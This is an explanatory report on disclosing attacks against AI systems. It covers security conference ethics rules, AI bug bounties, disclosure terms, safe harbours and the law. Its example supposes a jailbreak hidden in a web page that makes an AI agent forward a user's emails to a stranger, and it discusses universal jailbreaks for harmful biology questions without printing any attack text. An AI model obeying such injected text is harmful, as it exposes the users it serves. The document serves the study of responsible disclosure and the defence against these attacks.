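For an attack on Glaze, beneficence means comparing the artists whom publication would expose with those whom a warning would protect. Under respect for persons, a committee might also ask whether researchers may put artists at risk without their consent, even if more people gain than lose. The principles aren't ranked, so two careful researchers could apply them to the same attack and disagree about publishing it.

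The privacy group EPIC (2012) objected to the Menlo Report's guidelines in March 2012, while the Department of Homeland Security was still taking comments. It wanted the department to follow existing privacy law instead of adopting principles that nobody could enforce. For years, conferences didn't try to enforce them. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) studied 99 calls for papers (the documents that tell authors what to submit) from four leading security conferences. USENIX Security first mentioned ethics in 2013, in one sentence. IEEE S&P was the first of the four to mention the Menlo Report, in 2022.

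### The "hypocrite commits" affair

IEEE S&P had by then dealt with an embarrassing case. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could sneak flaws into Linux by submitting small changes that looked helpful. They sent patches to Linux developers from two anonymous Gmail addresses, without saying that it was an experiment.

The conference's statement, IEEE S&P (2021), openly describes what went wrong. Four reviewers put the paper in the top 5% of submissions. One briefly raised a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed up. When the authors posted their abstract on Twitter in November 2020, people objected, and the chairs asked the authors to consult their university's institutional review board, which oversees research on human subjects. The board decided the work wasn't human-subjects research, so the committee kept the paper.

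In an open letter, Linderud, Torres-Arias and colleagues asked the committee to reconsider. They warned that automated tools might copy a flawed change into other versions of Linux without copying the later fix. Another project by the Minnesota group revived the dispute in April 2021, and this time the whole committee investigated. It found that the review board had received too little detail about the experiment, and that the paper didn't follow the Menlo Report. A test on a simulated software project would have been at least as informative and much less risky.

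The evidence in the paper was weak too. Three of the five patches contained bugs, and the developers accepted none of them, though not necessarily because they had spotted the bugs. Of the other two, one was a valid fix and the researchers had sent the other by mistake. The chairs were planning a vote on retraction when the authors withdrew the paper.

For 2022, IEEE S&P promised a standing ethics committee and a box that any reviewer could tick to send it a paper. The committee would include people with a background in human-subjects research and could reject papers regardless of technical merit. Under the current call, for 2027, the committee consists of ordinary programme committee members, who can only suggest rejection to the chairs.

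The affair was about how researchers ran an experiment, not when they published an attack. But the chairs acknowledged that university boards may know nothing about disclosing vulnerabilities, which left conferences to judge disclosure themselves.

### What the four security conferences ask for

The table compares the latest rules, taken from the 2027 calls for papers of USENIX (*Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers*, 2026), IEEE S&P and NDSS, and from ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* for 2026.

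| Conference | Ethics statement | Telling the owner about a flaw | Code and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Strongly encouraged | No rule of its own; recommends the 2026 guidelines | Must release, or explain why not |
| IEEE S&P 2027 | Required, but can be "None" | Required by the deadline for replying to reviewers | Release strongly encouraged |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Required if the work raises concerns | Follows USENIX's 2026 guidelines | Must release, or explain why not |
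| NDSS 2027 | Optional | Should report, or discuss a plan, if the flaw could have a high impact | Release strongly encouraged after acceptance |

#### Ethics statements

USENIX made ethics sections compulsory in 2025. According to Hantke and colleagues, it rejected over 20% of papers in the first round of submissions, mainly because the section was missing. For 2026, USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) required up to a page on everyone the research might affect, the possible harms, and why the authors had decided to do the work and publish it. For 2027 the page is optional again, because USENIX expects papers using established methods to need little ethical analysis.

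Several of the 20 researchers Hantke's group interviewed would probably welcome the change, because they had warned that too many rules lead people to have a language model write the section. The drawback is that authors now decide for themselves whether their work is routine, and the Minnesota researchers would have judged that poorly.

#### Warning the owner

USENIX's 2026 guidelines have the most detailed disclosure rule. Authors should tell the responsible party as soon as they discover a flaw, because an attacker may find it too and a fix takes time. Authors who haven't done so before submitting must argue convincingly that the delay is better for users, or risk rejection. They must also name in the paper whom they told and describe what happened. For a flaw that affects many organisations, USENIX suggests going through a coordinating body such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which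 could suit an attack that works on dozens of companies' models.

IEEE S&P's rule covers flaws in deployed systems, so it would apply to Glaze, which artists use, but not to most of the academic defences that Carlini and others have broken.

None of the four conferences sets a minimum wait between warning the owner and publishing. USENIX expressly allows authors to disclose a flaw publicly while the paper is under review. Someone who warned a company on Monday and posted the attack on Tuesday wouldn't have missed any deadline, though they might have to justify the decision to an ethics committee.

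#### Harmful code

USENIX and ACM CCS both require an "Open Science" appendix that lists the paper's artefacts (its code, data and models) and explains any omissions. Both accept a risk of misuse as a reason. USENIX's 2026 exemption was for attacks that people might use "before defenses are deployed", which suggests that authors could withhold them only temporarily. The 2027 call mentions only "adversarial risk", so authors could more easily justify withholding an attack permanently. ACM CCS encourages authors who can't share everything to provide a redacted or partial version.

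For 2027, USENIX wants authors to show reviewers even the artefacts they won't release, if they can. This lets reviewers check a dangerous attack before the conference endorses it. But authors share the code through an anonymous link in the paper's appendix, so anyone who gets hold of the submission could get the code too. In January 2026, ACM CCS (2026) announced that intruders had downloaded about 500 submitted files through a breach of HotCRP, the website it uses for reviewing. Authors with a working attack on a live product would have good reason to offer a private demonstration instead.

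Authors must keep code public if they can release it. Under USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy*, failure to share such code leads to rejection, even after conditional acceptance. Testing whether the code works is a separate, optional step after acceptance. The IEEE S&P testing team will test an exploit whose release the authors have delayed, but not proprietary code that they will never release. ACM CCS's *Call for Artifacts* for 2025 let authors have code tested in confidence even if they meant to keep it private. That seems the better policy for dangerous attacks, since outsiders would at least know that someone other than the authors had run the code.

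#### Who checks

Ethics checks depend on reviewers noticing a problem, so an ethics committee may never see a paper that no reviewer flags. Hantke and colleagues describe the usual process at USENIX, IEEE S&P and NDSS. After a reviewer flags a paper, one or two members of the ethics committee read it, question the authors and make a recommendation, and the programme chairs decide. ACM CCS has no central ethics committee and leaves the matter to the chairs of each subject track.

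### NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR

Machine-learning conferences had ethics review before IEEE S&P did, and in 2021 the S&P chairs cited ICLR's process as a model. But the machine-learning conferences have looser rules on disclosing attacks.

The NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026) tells authors who expose a vulnerability to follow "the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". This leaves the timing to the owner, so an author could wait indefinitely if the owner's procedure has no end date. IEEE S&P sets a deadline, which gives companies less leeway and is much clearer for authors.

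NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code but doesn't require it, though it does require a checklist covering reproducibility, ethics and social impact. Papers that omit the checklist are rejected without review, according to a copy of the NeurIPS guidelines, but answering "no" to some questions usually doesn't count against a paper. Authors needn't write a separate section on broader impacts. ICML has required a short impact statement since 2024, but offers a stock sentence for authors who see nothing in particular to discuss.

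Ethics review at NeurIPS also starts when a paper is flagged. The NeurIPS (2026) call for ethics reviewers asked volunteers to read up to five papers each and suggest ways to reduce harm. Ethics reviewers can't reject a paper, but the programme committee can for gross violations. The committee has rarely done this, and it invited those authors to revise and resubmit their papers.

### One attack paper at two conferences

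Suppose a doctoral student finds a way past the safety filter of a company's chatbot, and the same method works on a model anyone can download. The student plans to submit the work to the second round of USENIX Security 2027, for which papers are due on 26 January.

If the student follows the 2026 guidelines, they tell the company about the attack before that date and report its response in the paper. Since the student tested a live service, the ethics appendix should also explain how the tests might have harmed the company and its other users. If the tests broke the terms of service, the student should have considered whether that was justified. The attack code is due on 29 January, marked as not for release.

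USENIX will publish papers from this round on 11 August. A company that heard on 26 January would have 197 days to improve its filter, more than twice the usual 90. But the student could post the paper online in February, so the conference's timetable doesn't guarantee the company any of that time.

Under the NeurIPS rules for 2026, the student would fill in the checklist and could leave out the code. The student should follow the company's disclosure procedure, but NeurIPS sets no date for starting it and doesn't require the paper to say whom the student warned. A reviewer who knows a lot about training models but little about security might see nothing to flag.

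Neither conference gives good guidance on what to do about the downloadable model. The student can warn its developer, but the developer can't recall the copies. USENIX acknowledges in its 2026 guidelines that not publishing is sometimes the most ethical choice, but the student has to decide whether that applies here. The case for publishing would depend on how soon others are likely to find the attack, and the student will rarely have good evidence about that.

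By the time either committee sees the paper, the student has already run the experiments. Hantke and colleagues describe earlier proposals to address this, including having researchers register a study before they start. Early advice on an attack could also cover whom to warn, though researchers discover many attacks by accident, including the one on ChatGPT's training data.

### Do authors comply?

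Hantke and colleagues searched papers from the four security conferences for words related to ethics. Such words were almost absent until the late 2000s but appeared in 22.3% of papers in 2024, ranging from 16.5% at ACM CCS to 28.3% at USENIX. USENIX had not yet made an ethics section compulsory, so most authors who raised ethics did so by choice or at a reviewer's request. The count doesn't measure how well they handled a flaw, and part of the rise may come from growth in research on human subjects.

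In the study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at security conferences, only about 18%, or roughly 130, came with code that ran. The papers date from 2013 to 2022, before USENIX and ACM CCS required authors to share their code or explain why they hadn't, so the share may be higher now.

Evidence on whom researchers warned is weaker. Koch and colleagues' 2026 counts come from only 42 papers on security and privacy in general, so they can't be used to estimate how often researchers warn others about attacks on AI.

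A better count is possible for USENIX's 2026 papers, because authors had to write an ethics appendix and name whom they had told. Someone could read the appendix of every paper attacking a deployed AI system. The appendix is optional in 2027, so repeating the count for that year would give some idea of whether the requirement had made a difference. A drop would be hard to interpret, though, because some authors might still warn companies without mentioning it.

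### After a published defence is broken

Conferences have much more power over a paper before they accept it than afterwards. The calls for papers described here contain no procedure for handling a defence that turns out not to work. NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication, even years later, if it violated the code of ethics, and ACM CCS can refer fabricated results to its publisher, which may retract the paper. Neither power is meant for honest mistakes. Carlini appealed to the IEEE S&P chairs over Sabre before the conference took place, but that also had no effect.

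Retraction would be too harsh for most broken defences, including those like thermometer encoding whose inventors tested them seriously. Readers need a notice on the paper's web page with a link to the attack. The case for formally correcting Sabre is stronger, because the published paper reported a mathematically impossible accuracy.

IEEE S&P publishes a short review with each accepted paper, listing the committee's reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns. Authors can add a reply. The committee could use the review to warn readers about a doubtful test, but the review is part of the final PDF, so it can't cover attacks discovered later.

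Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious remedy in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. They argue that peer review inevitably lets some misleading or wrong papers through, and that conferences have no robust way to correct them. Their track would give critics a reputable place to publish. They include a sample submission about a paper that ICLR selected for a talk in 2025.

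A refutations track could suit attacks on defences especially well. Many successful attacks use familiar techniques, so reviewers looking for novelty may reject them even when the result matters to users. Reviewers in this track could concentrate on whether the attack works. They would need to run the code and hear from the defence's authors, since critics make mistakes too, as happened in the first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere.

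USENIX invited replication papers that "verify, refute, or refine" earlier results in its 2026 call, but dropped the category for 2027. NeurIPS lets authors label a paper "Negative Results" but warns that it expects a high standard. A paper that attacks someone else's defence might qualify for this label if it explains why the defence failed.

Even a good refutations track would be slow. A paper submitted to USENIX in January appears in August, and an artist relying on a broken tool could post many pictures in that time. Critics would still need to warn users directly. They would use the conference paper to get the details checked and receive some credit for the work.

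## Reporting flaws in deployed AI systems: companies, bounties and the law

Conferences tell researchers to warn the owner of a flawed system, but leave most of the details to the owner. For a commercial AI product, the company sets rules for where to send the report, what counts as a vulnerability and when the finder may publish. Many companies also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports.

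Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak, a passage of text that makes a company's chatbot ignore its safety rules when typed into the chat. The text also works as a prompt injection. If someone hides it in a web page that the company's AI agent reads for a user, the agent forwards the user's emails to a stranger. The same text works on three other companies' models.

### Where the report goes

Many AI companies have no public channel for reporting flaws. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 40% paid bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying, 8% gave little more than a contact address, and 36% had no public channel. Only 8% of companies that build the underlying models lacked one.

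Large companies can have too many channels for reporting flaws. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives one email address for reporting jailbreaks, and the company's bounty rules from May 2026 give another. Both documents direct reports of flaws in its websites and infrastructure to HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations. OpenAI has separate bounties for security and safety, and its staff may move a report between them.

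In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that the company channels existed, which Longpre and colleagues think helps explain why so many jailbreaks end up on social media. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Most forms had a set field only for the model's name, though a developer also needs to know which version failed and whether the researcher reached it through a website, an API or another company's product.

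### Does it count as a vulnerability?

A traditional security flaw lets someone read, change or block something they shouldn't. The hidden text on the web page qualifies because it exposes a user's emails. The typed version only gets the chatbot to give a user an answer that they asked for and the company forbids.

Company policies mostly follow this distinction. Piao's group counted how often policies put each type of AI flaw in or out of scope. Model extraction was in scope in 9 of 10 mentions and prompt injection in 10 of 14, but jailbreaking in only 3 of 11.

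Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2023, saying that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs" (TechTarget). These are good reasons to think bounties are poorly suited to jailbreaks, but jailbreaks can still be harmful. Someone who extracts instructions for a biological weapon endangers people who have never used the chatbot. Piao and colleagues found that most publicly recorded AI incidents concerned unsafe content, which company policies often exclude.

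The main bounty terms of four large companies are below. They come from OpenAI (2026) and its Bio Bounty page; Anthropic's bounty rules and *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026); SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*; and Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*.

| Company | What the public AI or security bounty covers | Jailbreaks | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
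| OpenAI | Hijacked agents, leaks of company secrets, ways round account controls | Excluded, but a private programme pays for some | $50,000, in the private programme |
| Anthropic | Infrastructure and code | Excluded, but a private programme pays for some | $35,000, in the private programme |
| Google | Security and abuse flaws in AI products | Excluded, though Google encourages reports | $20,000 |
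| Microsoft | Security flaws in Copilot | Harmful content classified separately from security flaws | $30,000 |

It is less clear whether bounties cover prompt injection. SecurityWeek lists it among Google's exclusions, but Longpre and colleagues say that three of Google's four categories of prompt attack are in scope. Microsoft excluded prompt injections unless they reached other users' privileged information, according to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024). The researcher should therefore describe the stolen emails first, because a report that presents the same text as a way to make a chatbot misbehave might go to a different team and earn nothing.

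OpenAI's safety bounty also requires a prompt injection to work at least 50% of the time. This threshold keeps staff from spending time on flukes, but it is a poor measure of danger. An injection that works 40% of the time would not qualify, yet an attacker who got it in front of 1,000 users' agents would hijack about 400 of them. Whether an injection qualifies also depends on how many times the company tests it. One that works 60% of the time has about a one-in-six chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten attempts, and so missing the threshold.

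#### A wider definition and an appeal

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee want companies to accept reports of flaws, which they define as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. The company would state both in a model card, a public document that describes what the model is for and its known limits. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to help with weapons is a flaw if the company states in the card that the chatbot won't give such help, but not if the card describes a raw model with no protections.

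A single mistake usually wouldn't count as a reportable flaw, because people expect a model to make some. A spam filter that misses one email is working normally, but an easy method for getting emails past it would be worth reporting.

The finder would submit sample inputs and outputs, and could appeal to an independent panel if the company rejected them. The panel could examine data that the company considers too sensitive to show the finder. Once the company accepted a flaw, an automated system would keep the samples and use them to test later versions of the model, since a flaw can come back after retraining.

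The company would still write the card, so it could avoid reports by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause, which would bring a popular use of the model into scope even if the card left it out. Somebody would have to decide how popular a use must be to count. The appeal seems the more valuable part of the proposal, because Anthropic, for example, currently decides at its "sole discretion" whether a reported vulnerability exists.

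### What the finder may publish

Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But its bounty rules forbid researchers to reveal even the existence of a flaw until they have written confirmation from the company. The rules refer researchers to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines but don't themselves set a deadline for Anthropic to agree. Anthropic does set a disclosure deadline for flaws it finds in other companies' software.

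OpenAI's first bounty had a similar rule. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), finders had to keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI authorised disclosure, which the company aimed to do within 90 days. Unlike Project Zero's deadline, this target left the final decision on disclosure to OpenAI.

The private jailbreak programmes restrict disclosure further. Anthropic's pays for universal jailbreaks (ones that work across a wide range of prompts) that extract detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Participants get free access to a model for testing but must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They can tell people that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they can't publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it.

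#### The case for confidentiality

A working universal jailbreak for biology questions would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. A fix may block only one version of a jailbreak, as OpenAI's fix for the repeated-word prompt did, so publishing a "resolved" jailbreak could help someone find the next one. The test questions are themselves sensitive. The chance to earn $35,000 also gives people who might otherwise post a jailbreak online a reason to report it privately. Anthropic's stated aims include encouraging people to use one central, legitimate channel.

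#### The case that the money buys silence

The agreement still applies after a flaw is fixed and has no stated end date, so it protects Anthropic's reputation as well as the public. Outsiders can't check the fix or learn from the failure. The terms are also lopsided, because Anthropic may publish the data participants submit, while participants need permission to publish their own discoveries. A doctoral student who needs papers more than money might reasonably decline to take part.

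Keeping the method confidential seems justified for biology jailbreaks, but companies don't need to keep everything else secret. A company could regularly publish how many universal jailbreaks people had found and how long each took to fix. It could also let finders publish fixed jailbreaks after a set period unless it gave a specific reason for a longer delay. Customers would then know something about how often the safeguards fail, while attackers would learn very little.

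#### When a company doesn't act

Some researchers publish flaws because the company has stopped answering. Security researcher Johann Rehberger reported prompt-injection flaws in Windsurf, an AI coding assistant, in May 2025. By his account in *Hijacking Windsurf* (2025), the company acknowledged the report but didn't answer later questions, so he published the flaws about three months after reporting them. Developers who used the tool could then at least be careful about which files they let it read.

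OpenAI's policy is to respect other developers' disclosure processes when it finds flaws in their software, "subject to exceptions". It would be fair for AI companies to allow outside researchers similar exceptions.

### When other companies' models share the flaw

The researcher's text works on four companies' models, but the first company to receive the report probably won't tell the other three. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic asks finders to report separately to each affected company and promises never to restrict them from doing so.

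That promise is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's private programme, which bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks outside it without consent. A participant who finds a jailbreak that also works on other developers' models should get written permission before warning anyone else. Anthropic could remove the doubt by amending the agreement to allow confidential reports to those developers.

Finding out who is affected by a flaw and which rules apply can be harder than filling in several companies' forms. By the FLARE-AI group's count, Anthropic's form has five required fields, Google's has eight or nine, and OpenAI's security form has four. Some coordinating bodies ask for much more information. CISA's form has 18 to 20 required fields, at least as many as those three forms combined.

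FLARE-AI is the group's attempt to fix this with a single open-source form. The form has six required fields, and the answers to early yes-or-no questions determine which further questions appear. The finder can download the report or send it through the system to chosen developers, government agencies and public databases. The system suggests recipients if the report names a particular model. It doesn't store reports by default, which makes it a less attractive target for thieves.

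Several organisations have agreed to connect to FLARE-AI, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop it. Security researchers tried prototypes on real flaws they had found earlier, and the group fixed problems they pointed out. But nobody has yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

The idea builds on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and other colleagues. FLARE-AI takes its broad definition of a reportable flaw from that paper. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which disclosure centres would send each report to the organisations that subscribe to its tags. Meta might subscribe to reports about Llama 3.3, for example, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity.

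Sending a report to more people makes a leak more likely. If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking it (an invented figure), the chance of a leak would be about 4% with four recipients and 26% with 30. For this reason, Project Zero by default does not tell affected third parties. A sensible compromise would be to send the working attack text only to developers who can fix the flaw, and to send other recipients a description without it.

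A finder can also report through an intermediary that isn't tied to one developer. Mozilla's 0DIN programme covers flaws, including some jailbreaks, in models from several companies, though the exclusions differ by model. For instance, it won't pay for getting Cohere's Command R to discuss illicit substances.

None of these reporting systems can repair downloaded copies of a model, but businesses that run those copies could still learn through them that they should add their own filter. Most of those businesses would not be told this now.

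### Protecting the finder

A researcher testing a chatbot for flaws may have to make it break its rules, which the company's terms of service probably forbid. The company could close the researcher's account or even sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to promise not to do either to researchers acting in good faith.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. Researchers would have to avoid harming users, protect private data and keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. A company could let universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, or offer an independent appeal after a suspension.

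The proposal reports that researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended one of them, the artist Reid Southen, after he showed that it reproduced copyrighted images. Most of the other cases are anonymous. The proposal's evidence on how such risks affect research comes from informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues, and it acknowledges that these leave out people who were deterred from doing the research at all. This evidence shows that suspensions happen, but not how much research they prevent.

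A criminal could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what someone did, judged afterwards, so a person who caused harm would not qualify. This works well for lawsuits, which happen after the event, but less well for account bans, because a company may have to stop a suspicious user before it knows who they are. Advance approval deals with that problem but favours researchers with well-known employers.

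#### What companies have adopted

OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbour to research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. In a July 2024 copy of its bounty rules on Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, OpenAI promises to protect research on "model issues" that follows the policy. It does not pay for such reports, apart from rare rewards for academic papers.

In January, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbour for AI research that other companies can adopt. It covers tests specific to AI systems, such as attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. HackerOne also has an older safe harbour for ordinary security testing, and companies can adopt either or both. Companies that adopt the AI version promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if somebody else does, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support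 ‘good faith’ AI research*. The AI version doesn't change what a bounty covers, so a company can refuse to pay for jailbreaks and still protect the people who report them.

HackerOne says a company shouldn't decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and shouldn't withdraw protection afterwards. In its bounty rules, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who, "in our sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow them. Longpre's group criticised that kind of wording in 2024. The AI safe harbour entry in Anthropic's HackerOne record for May 2026 is blank, which doesn't show whether the company considered it. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* make its bounties subject to a separate legal safe harbour.

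HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for security research by default for new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Making both the default would probably help researchers more than another statement of principle.

### The law in late 2026

A company's promise not to sue doesn't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, allows both lawsuits and criminal cases. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, meaning research to test or fix a security flaw while avoiding harm to the public.

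The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that it doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. A researcher who shows that an agent leaks emails is plainly testing security, but one who shows that a hiring model is biased may not be.

Some tests remain legally risky whatever the researcher's intentions. In many places it is a crime to possess sexual images of children, including synthetic ones, so a researcher could break the law by saving evidence that an image generator produces them. FLARE-AI directs these cases to specialist authorities and does not accept the images.

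US copyright law also restricts bypassing technical protections. Researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and other faults in generative AI, but the Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress agreed. The office thought the obstacles came mainly from companies' control over their platforms, including account bans, which an exemption wouldn't change. The decision left researchers more dependent on companies' promises, though it didn't make this research illegal. The office reviews exemptions every three years, so researchers can ask again in 2027.

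#### Europe

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, has required makers of software and connected devices to report any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. From December 2027, they must also have a coordinated disclosure policy.

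The 24-hour deadline applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw, so a researcher's private demonstration doesn't trigger it. The act may not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website, because it applies to products and the remote services they depend on, not to online services in general. The act also doesn't give a safe harbour to the person who finds the flaw.

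The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does more for outside researchers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed this voluntary code, which companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, asks companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access and not to retaliate against them for testing a model and publishing what they find. The evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

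Six weeks is much shorter than an open-ended non-disclosure agreement. But the promise covers only evaluators whom a company has accepted, so a stranger who discovers a jailbreak may not be protected. A company can also ask for more time if publication would materially increase a serious risk, and it would probably make that claim about a biology jailbreak.

#### China

China gives researchers much less freedom over timing. Under rules in force since September 2021, vendors must report flaws in their network products to a government ministry within two days, and researchers can't publish details before a fix is available. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) adds that researchers can't share the details with overseas organisations other than the vendor.

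If these rules covered the flaw in the example, a researcher in China could warn an affected American company but couldn't send the details to a foreign coordinator that might warn the rest. If one vendor never fixed the flaw, the researcher could never publish the details.
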